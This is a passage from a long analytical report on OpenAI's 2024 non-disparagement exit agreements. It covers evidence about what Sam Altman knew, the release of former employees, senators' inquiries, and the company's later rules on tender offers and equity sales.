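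Yoon had left OpenAI shortly before Vox published the documents. Vox quoted no explanation from her or from Lightcap. Lightcap's document, the general release, contained both the ban on criticism and the statement that vested units were the only payment for accepting it, so someone who read it could understand what OpenAI was asking people to do without seeing the LLC agreement.

OpenAI also seems to have had mutual non-disparagement agreements with some former employees, and someone senior probably approved the company's side of them. So at least some leaders probably knew that OpenAI used non-disparagement terms, although they may not have known that the standard version put equity at risk.

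### What Altman's signature proves

Altman signed all three signature blocks on the last page of the agreement that governs Aestas, LLC, as chief executive of OpenAI GP. One was for OpenAI GP itself, one for the members listed in a schedule, and one for the existing members. He signed for the members as "attorney-in-fact", meaning OpenAI GP had authority to sign on their behalf. Altman therefore agreed to the cancellation clause for both the company and the people whose units it could cancel.

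Companies with many holders commonly use such an arrangement to avoid collecting hundreds of signatures, so it is not as bad as it sounds. The fact that Altman signed three times doesn't matter much either. All three signatures were on a single page, probably signed in one sitting, and they did not make him more likely to have read the rest.

The clause is on page 51, under the heading "Release of Claims". A warning on the cover refers readers to section 7 for its restrictions on transferring units, not its rules on cancelling them.

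The contract was also an "amended and restated" agreement, meaning that it replaced an earlier version. Kwon dated the provision to 2019, so the lawyers had probably carried it over from an older text. Lawyers usually point out what has changed when they bring an executive a revised contract to sign. If Altman read only a summary of the changes, he may never have seen the clause. That counts in his favour, but it is still unclear who signed the earlier version, which does not appear to be public.

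Altman's signature makes him responsible for the clause whether or not he read it, and it shows that he had the chance to read it. It is weak evidence that he did, because the contract needed the signature of OpenAI GP's chief executive and he would have signed it either way.

What people told Altman later matters more than his signature. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one in five chief executives takes in a clause like this when signing, the signature alone gives a 20% chance that Altman knew. If he didn't, and there was an even chance that someone told him between February and mid-May 2024, the total chance that he knew before the story broke rises to 60%. Two-thirds of that 60% comes from those last three months. Emails from the legal team during that period would be far better evidence than the signature, but none have become public.

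### Three explanations

Altman's denial was a lie if he knew about the clause and how his staff were using it. The evidence that he knew is indirect. His senior colleagues signed the letters and releases, and the provision lasted about five years. A source close to the company told Piper that the LLC agreement set up "multiple ways to retaliate" against departing employees who criticised OpenAI. So many overlapping powers look deliberate, but company lawyers often write broad, overlapping powers out of habit, without any particular person in mind.

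Altman may instead have signed the contract without reading the clause or understanding it. This fits how busy executives treat long contracts and his admission that he should have known. For this to be true, though, nobody can have explained the problem to him over the next 13 months, even after the team had started to fix it.

Or Altman may have known about the clause but not about its use. He could have seen the 60-day rule as a formality that would lead to an ordinary waiver of legal claims, as his staff did when they joined. This explanation best fits the wording of his post, but it is hard to reconcile with what he reportedly told his staff.

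Altman could easily have overlooked the clause in April 2023. The public evidence does not rule out that he heard nothing about the problem until 17 May 2024, but this is harder to believe because, by the company's own account, other people there had known for at least a month by then.

### Would a careful executive have taken the risk?

One argument for believing Altman is that no careful executive would knowingly have kept such a clause. The clause was bound to cause a scandal if it came out, OpenAI relied on recruiting people who could work almost anywhere, and the company could have offered severance pay in return for silence. This argument has some merit, since an executive who had thought hard about how to silence critics would probably not have stated the threat plainly in a letter to departing employees.

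But the risk looked smaller before the terms became public. The secrecy clause had helped keep them out of the news for years, even as hundreds of people left. An executive who knew about the terms at the start of 2024 could reasonably have expected them to stay out of the news.

The scandal did not do OpenAI lasting financial harm, either. Altman kept his job, and by May 2026 the company was worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. That was about ten times its valuation in the February 2024 employee share sale. An executive who predicted that the company could survive the publicity would have been right.

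The argument also works only if Altman was careful about scandals but not about contracts, since a careful executive would have read the terms of his staff's equity or asked a lawyer to explain them. At least three other senior people allowed their names to appear on the exit documents. They either saw the threat and did not expect trouble, or did not notice it. Either could also be true of Altman, so the argument does little to settle what he knew.

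### What Altman told his staff

Altman also denied knowing that the clause existed at an all-staff meeting, according to Futurism's summary of a 2025 court declaration by Markov, the former OpenAI researcher. Futurism placed the meeting shortly before Vox published the documents. It may have been the 22 May meeting at which OpenAI's leaders took questions about equity, or an earlier one.

If Futurism's summary is accurate, Altman denied more to his staff than he had in public. If he knew about the clause, he could still have truthfully written that he did not know "this was happening", but he could not have truthfully told employees that he did not know the clause existed. His exact words therefore matter, but Futurism did not quote them. Futurism also wrongly reported that employees had to sign the non-disparagement agreements early in their time at OpenAI. They signed them as they left.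 The Decoder described the denial slightly differently, reporting that Altman denied knowing of the agreements.

Markov said that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in the exit agreements (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). He inferred that Altman was probably also lying about other important subjects, including whether OpenAI was sincere about its charter, in which the company promises to put the safe development of AI for everyone's benefit first.

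Markov inferred that Altman had lied and did not claim to have seen it firsthand. In the longer quotation in The Decoder, he wrote that "this course of events led me to believe" that Altman had lied. The events were Altman's denial and the appearance of documents with his signature, which is the same evidence the public has. The published extracts do not mention any message or conversation in which Altman showed that he knew. Anyone who doubts that the signature proves knowledge has the same reason to doubt Markov's conclusion.

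His use of the word "involvement" was easier to defend. Altman was involved in the arrangement once he signed the contract, whether or not he read it. None of the reports quotes Altman telling employees that he had played no part in it, but if he did say that, he was wrong, even if he believed it.

Markov's job at Anthropic is a reason for some caution. But he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He is therefore unlikely to have accused Altman for gain, though he could still have been mistaken. OpenAI did not comment directly on what he said about Altman.

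The court never tested Markov's declaration. He made it to support a brief that he and 11 other former employees, including Kokotajlo, Hilton, Krueger and Saunders, wanted to submit in Musk's lawsuit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help her resolve the legal issues. She was deciding whether to dismiss the case, and at that stage judges generally ask whether the allegations would amount to a legal wrong if true. Her refusal was not a judgment on Markov's honesty, but it meant nobody cross-examined him and Altman did not have to reply.

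### The 2026 trial

Musk, who helped found OpenAI, claimed that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its mission as a charity to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and Altman testified on 12 May. Musk's lawyers could have asked Altman under oath when he learned about the exit terms.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo began by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). "I believe so," Altman replied. Molo told him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, and Altman said he had heard people say that. Altman also described himself as an honest and trustworthy businessperson, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

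KTVU reported that Molo then asked about Sutskever's November 2023 complaint to the board that Altman had shown a consistent pattern of lying, and about similar accusations from former directors. According to Tech Brew, Molo also suggested that Altman had misled the Senate in 2023 by testifying that he had no equity in OpenAI, when he had an indirect stake through the startup investor Y Combinator. Altman's lawyers later complained to the court of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

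Neither Bloomberg's report nor KTVU's account of the cross-examination mentions the exit agreements. If Molo had confronted Altman with his denial and his three signatures, somebody would probably have reported it, though the transcript could contain a short exchange that reporters left out.

Two other witnesses might have been able to say what OpenAI's leaders knew. Rosie Campbell, apparently the Rosemary Campbell who had joined Markov's brief, worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, so she was an employee when Altman spoke to staff about the clause. Tasha McCauley sat on the nonprofit's board from November 2018 to November 2023, a period that included the clause's introduction and Altman's signature. In its report on their testimony, The Mendocino Voice (2026) described Campbell's concerns about safety work and McCauley's about Altman's leadership but did not mention the exit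 terms.

McCauley said that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it. If she was right, it is somewhat more likely that his denial in May 2024 was false. But she had left the board six months before he made it, and a general reputation for dishonesty cannot show whether he knew about one clause in a long contract.

Musk's lawyers had little legal reason to raise the subject. The claims against OpenAI that reached the jury were breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and neither depended on how the company treated people who resigned. Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) lists criticisms of OpenAI's recent conduct, but in that list it mentions the silencing of staff only by citing senators' letters about attempts to "muzzle employee-whistleblowers". The same passage describes Kokotajlo's resignation but does not mention that he refused to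 sign.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had missed the deadline for suing. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the verdict as essentially a technicality. Because it rested on the deadline, the verdict did not establish that Altman had been truthful about the exit terms or anything else. Musk said he planned to appeal, but an appeal about the deadline would not require a court to decide what Altman knew in May 2024.

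## The release of former employees

Between 18 and 23 May 2024, OpenAI and its chief executive withdrew the threat through three sets of promises to former employees, each going further than the last. None of these promises ended a former employee's duty to keep OpenAI's secrets.

### From a private offer to a general release

In his post of 18 May, which Pixel Envy quoted, Altman promised that OpenAI would not claw back vested equity from people who refused to sign. Most former employees had signed, and he did not mention them. Under paragraph 11 of the general release, signers who criticised the company could still lose their units for breaking the agreement. Altman's words "full stop" seemed to extend the promise to them, but relying on that would have been risky.

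Altman made a separate offer to former employees who had already signed. If they were worried about an old agreement, they could contact him and the company would fix it. They had to ask to be released, which meant telling the chief executive that they might want to criticise his company. A commenter on *OpenAI Exodus* wondered whether anyone who wrote to Altman would end up on a blacklist. Private fixes could also have varied from person to person, and the secrecy clause would have made it hard to compare them.

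On 22 May, in a statement to Vox that it largely repeated to Gizmodo and Bloomberg, OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork. It also promised to release former employees from their existing non-disparagement obligations without their having to ask, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

The next day OpenAI wrote to the former employees. According to Bloomberg, which saw the message, the company said it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed. This closed the gap in Altman's post, because it also covered people who had signed and made no exception for those who broke the agreement.

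| | Altman's post, 18 May | Company statement, 22 May | Memo to former staff, 23 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Refusers, and signers who contacted Altman | Former employees generally | Former employees who received it |
| Cancelling vested units | Ruled out for refusing to sign | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Non-disparagement | To be "fixed" on request | Ended, unless mutual | Ended in some copies, "not intended" for enforcement in others |
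| Non-solicitation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Treated like non-disparagement |
| Confidentiality agreement from joining | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A non-solicitation agreement is a promise not to lure away a company's staff or business contacts. OpenAI released former employees from this promise only in the emails, which had more than one version.

### What the emails said

Comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* revealed the different versions. *OpenAI #8*, a June 2024 post on Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reprinted most of those comments with their writers' names.

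Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, quoted an email in which the company wrote that it "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". Saunders quoted a different statement, that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". OpenAI told Barnes by email that it would release her from the same two provisions as Schlatter, but not from the whole agreement. It also told her that it did not intend to enforce similar provisions in other documents she had signed.

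Schlatter's version is firmer but narrower. It freed Schlatter from two promises but left the rest of the general release in place, including the waiver of legal claims, the arbitration clause and the duty to keep the terms secret. Because of that duty, Schlatter asked OpenAI for permission before mentioning the release in public. The version Saunders quoted covers the whole agreement, and he assumed this included the secrecy clause. Read literally, it also covers the waiver of claims, so OpenAI would not use the waiver to defend itself if a former employee sued over an unpaid bonus. The company probably did not mean to go that far.

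Schlatter suggested that OpenAI had written differently to people who left before it began granting equity in 2019. That can't be the whole explanation, because Barnes had equity and received a version close to Schlatter's. OpenAI may have sorted people by the form they had signed.

### The secrets people still had to keep

The confidentiality agreement that employees signed on their first day was a separate contract, and OpenAI did not offer to release anyone from it. On 4 June 2024, twelve days after the memo, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI employees. They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns" to anyone except the companies themselves. Six of the 11 signed anonymously, including two who had already left OpenAI.

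In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of a new model, GPT-4 Omni, into a single week. A released former employee could have called this reckless once the newspaper had published it, but she could not safely have revealed it herself, because the release allowed criticism but not disclosure.

The law protects people who report crimes, but the letter's signers pointed out that many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They therefore asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

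Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought granting this request would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged right, so product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had included her in discussions of product launches knowing she might delay one. Mowshowitz backed the letter's other requests but thought this one would do more harm than good.

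Hilton, who signed the letter, said the joining paperwork had threatened people with the loss of vested equity if OpenAI fired them for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. The published pages of the LLC agreement use the word "Cause" without defining it. Hilton credited OpenAI with recently retracting the clause. On his account, someone who leaked after May 2024 could still lose their job and face a lawsuit, but would keep their vested units.

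### The exception for mutual agreements

A non-disparagement agreement is mutual if the company also promises not to disparage the employee. OpenAI had an ordinary reason to treat these agreements differently, because it could not drop its own promise without the former employee's consent. If it released only the employee, it would still be bound not to disparage someone who was free to criticise it. OpenAI could have released these employees anyway, but it chose not to.

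The standard general release was not mutual, because only the employee made the promise.

The exception probably mattered most for senior people. An engineer with seven days to sign a form had little chance of getting the company to make a promise in return. A departing executive with a lawyer and a public reputation could ask for one, and OpenAI had its own reasons to stay on good terms with such a person. Senior people had also seen more of how the company's leaders made decisions than almost anyone else. OpenAI may therefore have excluded some of the people with the most to say when it freed hundreds of others to speak.

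Little is known about which former employees were excluded from the release because their agreements were mutual. Piper, in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, named Sutskever as someone with a mutual agreement but did not explain how she knew. Hilton's "strong guess" was that the exception covered one early group of people who left and perhaps a handful of other senior employees. OpenAI did not say in its May statement how many people the exception covered.

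By August, OpenAI's public statements no longer mentioned the exception. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a reprint of a Washington Post report, quotes spokesperson Liz Bourgeois as saying, "We voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees back in May." Altman made much the same claim on X, also without mentioning the exception.

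This was wrong about May, when OpenAI expressly left some people out of the release. The company may have released them later in the summer, or its spokesperson may have been simplifying. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, still lists the exception in its summary of these events, though it may only be repeating what OpenAI said at the time.

### Does a one-sided promise bind the company?

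Mowshowitz, in *openai fallout*, doubted that the memo had any legal force. OpenAI and its former employees had not signed a new agreement, the employees had given nothing in return, and it was unclear whether the memo's writer had the authority to waive the company's rights. Barnes also noticed that her original agreement allowed changes only in writing, signed by both sides.

The objection that the former employees gave nothing in return is the weakest of these. California law governs the general release, and section 1541 of the state's Civil Code allows one party to release another from an obligation in writing "with or without new consideration". An email can count as writing. The missing signature is a stronger objection, but the signature requirement applies to changes to the contract. Arguably, OpenAI left the contract unchanged and gave up a right under it, which a company can usually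 do alone.

The choice of words probably mattered more. "Is releasing you" gives up the right immediately, while "does not intend to enforce" describes a plan, and Mowshowitz was right that companies can change their plans. But he was too sweeping when he wrote in *OpenAI #8* that OpenAI had promised nothing more than a statement of intent, because the public statement and Schlatter's email both used the stronger word.

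Even the weaker wording gave some protection to people who acted on it, because courts can stop a company from going back on an assurance that someone has reasonably relied on. A former employee who read the memo and then published a critical article would have had a credible argument for this protection, though a stated intention supports that argument less strongly than a promise would.

To enforce the clause, OpenAI's lawyers would also have had to tell an arbitrator that the company still held a right it had told reporters it was giving up. Hilton thought enforcing one of these agreements would have looked extremely bad in any case. By the end of July, Kwon, whose name had been on the old separation letters, had told US senators in writing that the terms were void, which made it hard to argue that nobody with authority had approved the release.

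The promise to stay silent had almost no force for anyone who had received an email from OpenAI, whatever the email said. Former employees had more reason to worry about forms of retaliation that the memo did not cover, such as being excluded from share sales.

### Did the release reach everyone?

Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees, a cautious way to describe a release with exceptions. One commenter on *openai fallout* thought OpenAI might have written to only a limited group, gained good publicity and left its best-known safety researchers under the old terms. Researchers still bound by those terms could not have said so without breaking the agreement.

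Hilton, Barnes and Schlatter publicly confirmed their release, and Mowshowitz reproduced a confirmation from another former employee, Andrew Carr. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted only five people who had publicly reported being released, out of more than 500 who might have signed. It put the total who had publicly reported not being subject to the terms at seven.

The post took its name from the "warrant canary", a notice in which a company states that it has never received a secret government order for its users' data. If the company later receives one, it removes the notice so that readers can infer what happened. The compilers' version needed no earlier notice, because they asked everyone who was free to speak to say so and hoped readers would notice who stayed silent.

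Few former employees answered the request, presumably because most had not bothered to reply or had never seen it. Hilton suggested other reasons: some were taking their time over what to say, some did not want their names attached to a controversy, and most had no wish to disparage their old employer and so did not see their release as a big deal.

Piper had better evidence, because people could talk to her in private. She had spoken to around half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them told her afterwards that they had received it. Many others later told her the same. Although she had published a secure contact number, she had heard from nobody who had signed after 2019 and been left out, except people with mutual agreements.

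The confirmations from six of Piper's contacts make it very unlikely that OpenAI released only a few former employees, but they are consistent with a release that missed a sizeable minority. If OpenAI had released half of its former employees, chosen at random, the chance that all six would be among them would be 1 in 64. If it had released 80%, the chance would be about 26%. The "many others" are further evidence of a broad release. So is the likelihood that people who talk to a reporter investigating OpenAI include critics, whom the company had the most reason to leave out.

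The compilers were not fully persuaded and wanted to hear from former employees in government and in organisations that test AI models. They found it odd that so few of those people had spoken up. Piper guessed that OpenAI had released any of them who had signed.

She found that people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email, although everyone she knew of in that group who wrote to human resources got a release. These early leavers had no equity at risk, but they had to learn from the news that they could ask for a release.

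### What senators asked

After reports about rushed safety testing and the whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024), four Democrats and an independent, wrote to Altman on 22 July with 12 questions. They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements against current or former staff. They also asked the company to remove any other terms it could use to punish people for raising concerns in public, such as the power to keep them out of tender offers.

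Kwon replied on 31 July. He wrote that OpenAI had voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees and had told employees so in May, according to a letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024). The company had followed up in July with another message and updated documents.

Kwon also described an "Integrity Line", which OpenAI had opened in March 2024 so that staff could raise concerns anonymously, including concerns about AI safety. At the time, the company was still asking departing employees to promise lifelong silence. Kwon added that the employee handbook now prohibited retaliation and made clear that staff could report to any government agency.

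In his shorter letter of 1 August, Grassley asked for the revised agreements. His staff had already spoken to OpenAI's staff twice in July and requested records. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had sought OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether it had agreed. This question bore directly on the SEC complaint, which alleged that staff needed the company's consent, and the answer could have shown whether anyone had treated that requirement as real.

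OpenAI told the press the same day that it had voided the terms for everyone. Altman went further than the May memo, writing that the company had also voided the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. If OpenAI had amended the LLC agreement to match, this was a real improvement over a promise not to use that power, which would leave it in the contract. But Grassley's spokesperson told the Post that the company had not yet handed over the documents that could have confirmed the change, Press Herald reported.

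A week later, Warren and Trahan asked for copies of the May and July messages and of the new documents. They also asked which would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employment, severance or non-disclosure agreement. The question mattered because employers often state that a handbook is not a contract, so an employee who relied on the handbook to report something confidential might find that the agreement she had signed still forbade it.

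### The exit paperwork since then

By August 2024, OpenAI had released former employees from their old promises, but this did not settle what it would ask of people who left later. The company told Congress that it had updated its documents, and according to AIWI's summary, it also removed non-disparagement clauses from future contracts. Both accounts describe what OpenAI took out without giving the text that remained.

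That text matters because the old release did much more than ban criticism. OpenAI could have deleted the ban and still asked departing employees to keep the agreement's terms secret, waive their legal claims and give up any money from a government investigation. Most of this would be ordinary in an exit agreement that came with severance pay. The secrecy clause would be the most important to look for, because it kept the old terms out of public view for years.

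The conduct of people who left later offers a partial check. Campbell, the safety researcher who testified at Musk's trial, left OpenAI at the end of 2024, after the company had updated its paperwork. Her testimony proves little, because even the old release let people comply with a court order. But she also appears to have voluntarily joined the brief that 12 former employees offered in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. This suggests either that she had not promised to stay silent or that she did not expect OpenAI to enforce such a promise. It does not show what terms OpenAI gave to people who resigned in 2025 and 2026, or to those it dismissed, to whom it may have offered severance pay with separate conditions.

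## Who could sell their equity after the release

In its memo of 23 May 2024, OpenAI promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, but it did not promise to let them sell. Under the Aestas, LLC agreement, the company could still choose which former employees took part in a tender offer, and it could buy any of them out for cash at "fair market value". It could have done either without breaking the promise in the memo.

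At least one former employee saw the problem within days and asked the company in late May whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers "under any circumstances", and whether it would ever force former employees to sell at fair market value. He shared his emails with a reporter, and CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* said on 11 June that he was still waiting for an answer. OpenAI told CNBC it was responding to individual inquiries.

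Staff were discussing the same subject inside the company. One employee, who had just resigned, wrote in an internal Slack channel that the leaders' responses had destroyed his trust in them. He asked Altman how he expected people to trust him with artificial general intelligence when he had failed at the "much more basic task" of not threatening people who left.

### How earlier sales treated people who had left

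To calm these worries, OpenAI circulated an account of how its tender offers worked. It had held three: in mid-2021, between April and June 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024. It hoped to hold about one a year, if the company and the market were doing well enough.

Internal documents seen by CNBC divided sellers into three groups. Current employees went first, and in at least two of the tender offers they could each sell up to $10 million. Former employees typically sold months later, with a limit of $2 million. Those who had joined competitors could not take part in the official tender offer and instead sold in separate deals, to OpenAI or to investors it had approved.

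The lower limit mattered most to people with large holdings. Someone with $10 million in vested units could have sold them all in one tender offer while she worked at OpenAI. After leaving, she would have needed five tender offers, or about five years at the planned pace, if the price stayed the same. She would also have had a reason to stay on good terms with the company throughout.

OpenAI said it separated the groups because it did not want to delay sales for current staff, and because it wanted to know how much they would sell before it committed to terms for anyone else. It said it excluded competitors' employees because the law required it to give everyone in a tender offer the same information. Earlier sellers had seen detailed financial data and unannounced details of negotiations with Microsoft, which OpenAI understandably did not want a rival's staff to read. Neither reason really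 explains why former employees' limit was one-fifth of current employees', except that the lower limit left more of the buyers' money for current staff.

One lawyer told CNBC there was a "plausible argument" for a lawsuit over the treatment of people who joined competitors, because federal regulators had voted to ban employers from penalising such moves. A court set that ban aside in August 2024, before it took effect, though California's own law against non-compete agreements remained. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, thought OpenAI was being aggressive but said private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over how people resell their equity.

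OpenAI's spokesperson gave CNBC the same assurance about equal prices that the company had given Vox, and added that equal pricing had applied regardless of what people had signed when they left. But the assurance covered only "eligible" people. The exit paperwork required sellers to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", so even a former employee who had signed everything could not be sure of qualifying.

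### Could OpenAI have bought the units for nothing?

Former employees told CNBC that every time they received units, they had to send the US Internal Revenue Service a form stating that the grant's fair market value was $0. CNBC saw a copy. Some former employees asked OpenAI whether this meant it could buy them out for nothing. The forms may be the source of Mowshowitz's claim that the official value of the units was zero.

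A unit was a share in future profits. People who receive such an interest commonly report its value as zero for tax purposes, because they would get nothing if the company closed that day, but the same unit could be worth a great deal three years later. A zero on the forms therefore doesn't establish that the units were worthless.

Section 7.5(c) of the Aestas, LLC agreement also uses the term "Fair Market Value", for property that a former member has to return, to mean the property's value when the company distributed it. If the buyout clause used the term in a similar way, OpenAI would have had to pay what the units were worth when it bought them. OpenAI could hardly have argued that they were worth nothing a few months after investors had valued it at $80 billion or more.

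A low price was a more realistic danger than a price of zero. The definition of fair market value is not public and may have let the company choose the valuation method. Units reportedly sold for $210 in late 2024 and about $430 in October 2025, so even at a fair price, someone OpenAI bought out for $1 million in late 2024 would have missed a gain of about $1 million within a year.

OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell equity back for $0. CNBC reported no answer from the company on whether it had forced a sale at any other price, or on how it would set the price of a forced sale.

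### The rules OpenAI announced in June 2024

About a week after CNBC's report, OpenAI sent out new rules through the software it used to manage staff equity. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) described them on 24 June. Current and former staff, including advisers, would have the same sales limit. People who had joined competitors could take part in official tender offers like any other former employee. OpenAI also wrote that it "will not enforce any provision" forcing people to sell at fair market value, and that it would revise its equity documents to match.

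This settled the former employee's question about forced sales but only partly answered his question about exclusion, because equal limits help only people the company allows to sell. CNBC did not report whether sellers still had to satisfy OpenAI that they had followed its policies.

The rules had one stated exception. If a tender offer was oversubscribed, meaning people wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy, current staff would take priority. Suppose investors agree to buy $1.6 billion of equity, current staff want to sell $1.2 billion, and former staff want to sell $800 million. Current staff would sell everything they offered, and former staff would sell half. If the two groups shared the shortfall in proportion to what they offered, each would sell 80%.

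OpenAI could replace the policy it had announced as easily as it had replaced the old one. Its promise to revise the documents covered forced sales, but CNBC reported no similar promise to amend section 7.9, which let OpenAI GP choose who could sell. In July, when five U.S. senators raised the exclusion of critics from tender offers, OpenAI replied only that it would not cancel vested equity and had updated its documents accordingly. This was odd because by then it could have cited better rules.

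### The sales that followed

OpenAI has since held three large sales, roughly in line with its plan for one a year. Former employees took part in all of them.

| Sale | Buyer | Limit per person | Position of former employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tender offers (at least two) | Outside investors | $10 million for current staff, $2 million for former staff | Sold months later |
| Late 2024 | SoftBank | $10 million | Behind current staff if oversubscribed, with $2 million guaranteed |
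| October 2025 | Several investors | $30 million | Took part, and the sale had room to spare |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI itself | Not reported | Took part |

According to Goldman, eligible holders had $2 billion of equity to sell in the first sale under the new rules, but SoftBank would buy at most $1.6 billion. Every eligible current employee could sell the full $10 million, while former employees were sure of only $2 million, which had been their limit under the old rules.

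Former employees probably sold as much as they wanted to in the SoftBank deal. CNBC's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025) later put the deal at $1.5 billion, a little less than SoftBank had been willing to spend, although that figure may be the size the parties planned, not the final total.

In the October 2025 sale, OpenAI authorised up to $10.3 billion and people sold $6.6 billion. If investors were ready to buy the full amount, current staff did not need their priority. Sellers had to have held their equity for more than two years, which did not in itself disadvantage people who had left. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that more than 600 current and former employees sold, and that around 75 reached the $30 million limit. Together, those 75 would have sold about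 $2.25 billion, a third of the total. The reports do not separate current from former staff, so they do not show whether the higher limit applied to both.

Little is known about the terms of the 2026 sale. Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI bought the shares itself. OpenAI bought at a valuation of $852 billion, about the same as in its latest funding round, even though a company buying shares from former employees has an interest in paying less.

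OpenAI also allowed at least one smaller sale. Mascarenhas's *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares* reports that a few people, some of whom had already left the company, sold roughly $240 million of OpenAI shares to SoftBank, apparently in spring 2025. It is unclear who chose the sellers or whether anyone else could have joined them. The June 2024 rules covered tender offers, so they may not have stopped OpenAI from letting a few people sell privately while everyone else waited.

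Former employees waited longer for permission to donate their equity. OpenAI had held "donation rounds" in 2021 and 2022, which let staff give some of their units to charity, but in 2024 it planned to limit any future rounds to current employees. The June rules did not mention donations. *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (Field, 2025) reports that the company opened a round to both current and former employees in November 2025. A source told Field that this was about 18 months late and that the short deadline made it hard for some people to take part. The same source put the fair market value at about $483 a share, 12% more than investors had paid the month before.

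### Whether OpenAI kept any critic out

No former employee appears to have said publicly that OpenAI excluded them from a sale after June 2024 for criticising it or refusing to sign. This is moderately good evidence that it excluded nobody for those reasons. Someone OpenAI left out of an earlier sale might never have heard about it, but later sales have made headlines. Several of OpenAI's critics were also free to speak and willing to oppose it in court, so they would probably have complained if it had excluded them.

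Former employees might have had reasons not to complain publicly. Anyone who still held OpenAI equity needed the company's cooperation to sell it, and a complaint could have made that harder. Piper had also found that people could not share details of a tender offer.

No prominent critic is publicly known to have sold, either. Goldman noted that Dario Amodei and two others who left OpenAI to found Anthropic seemed to qualify for the 2024 sale, but Anthropic would not say whether any of its employees took part. Kokotajlo and the unnamed man whom OpenAI had threatened with exclusion could give the most useful evidence, but neither seems to have said whether the company later invited him to sell.

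### What replaced the units

OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and former employees' units became shares. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026) describes these shares as common stock and says newer grants are often restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once certain conditions are met. Aspiriant is not an official source, but a wealth manager seeking clients among OpenAI's staff. Its account fits OpenAI's statement that all holders now have traditional stock. According to OpenAI, current and former employees and investors other than Microsoft together held 47% of the business after the change.

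OpenAI does not appear to have explained what happened to the LLC agreement. The old clauses let the company cancel "Units" or buy out an "interest" in Aestas, so they should have no direct effect on shares that a person owns in the new corporation. They could still matter if Aestas continues to exist and holds the shares for people. OpenAI could also have written similar powers into its new stock agreements, as many private companies do. Without seeing those agreements, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI still has the power to buy people out.

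OpenAI has kept its control over sales. Aspiriant lists "eligibility rules for tender participation" among the features of OpenAI equity in 2026. In a July 2025 notice, a few months before the reorganisation, OpenAI warned outside buyers that it would not recognise sales that bypassed its transfer restrictions, and that anything bought that way would be worthless. Former employees who want cash still generally have to wait for OpenAI to arrange a sale.

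A stock market listing would let former employees sell to anyone after a lock-up, a period in which existing holders agree not to sell. OpenAI would also have to publish its charter, bylaws and main employee stock plans with its prospectus, so former employees could check whether it had kept any power to buy them out. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed a prospectus. Fortune (2026) noted that the verdict in Musk's lawsuit had removed one obstacle to a listing, but later that month the company was reportedly considering a delay.
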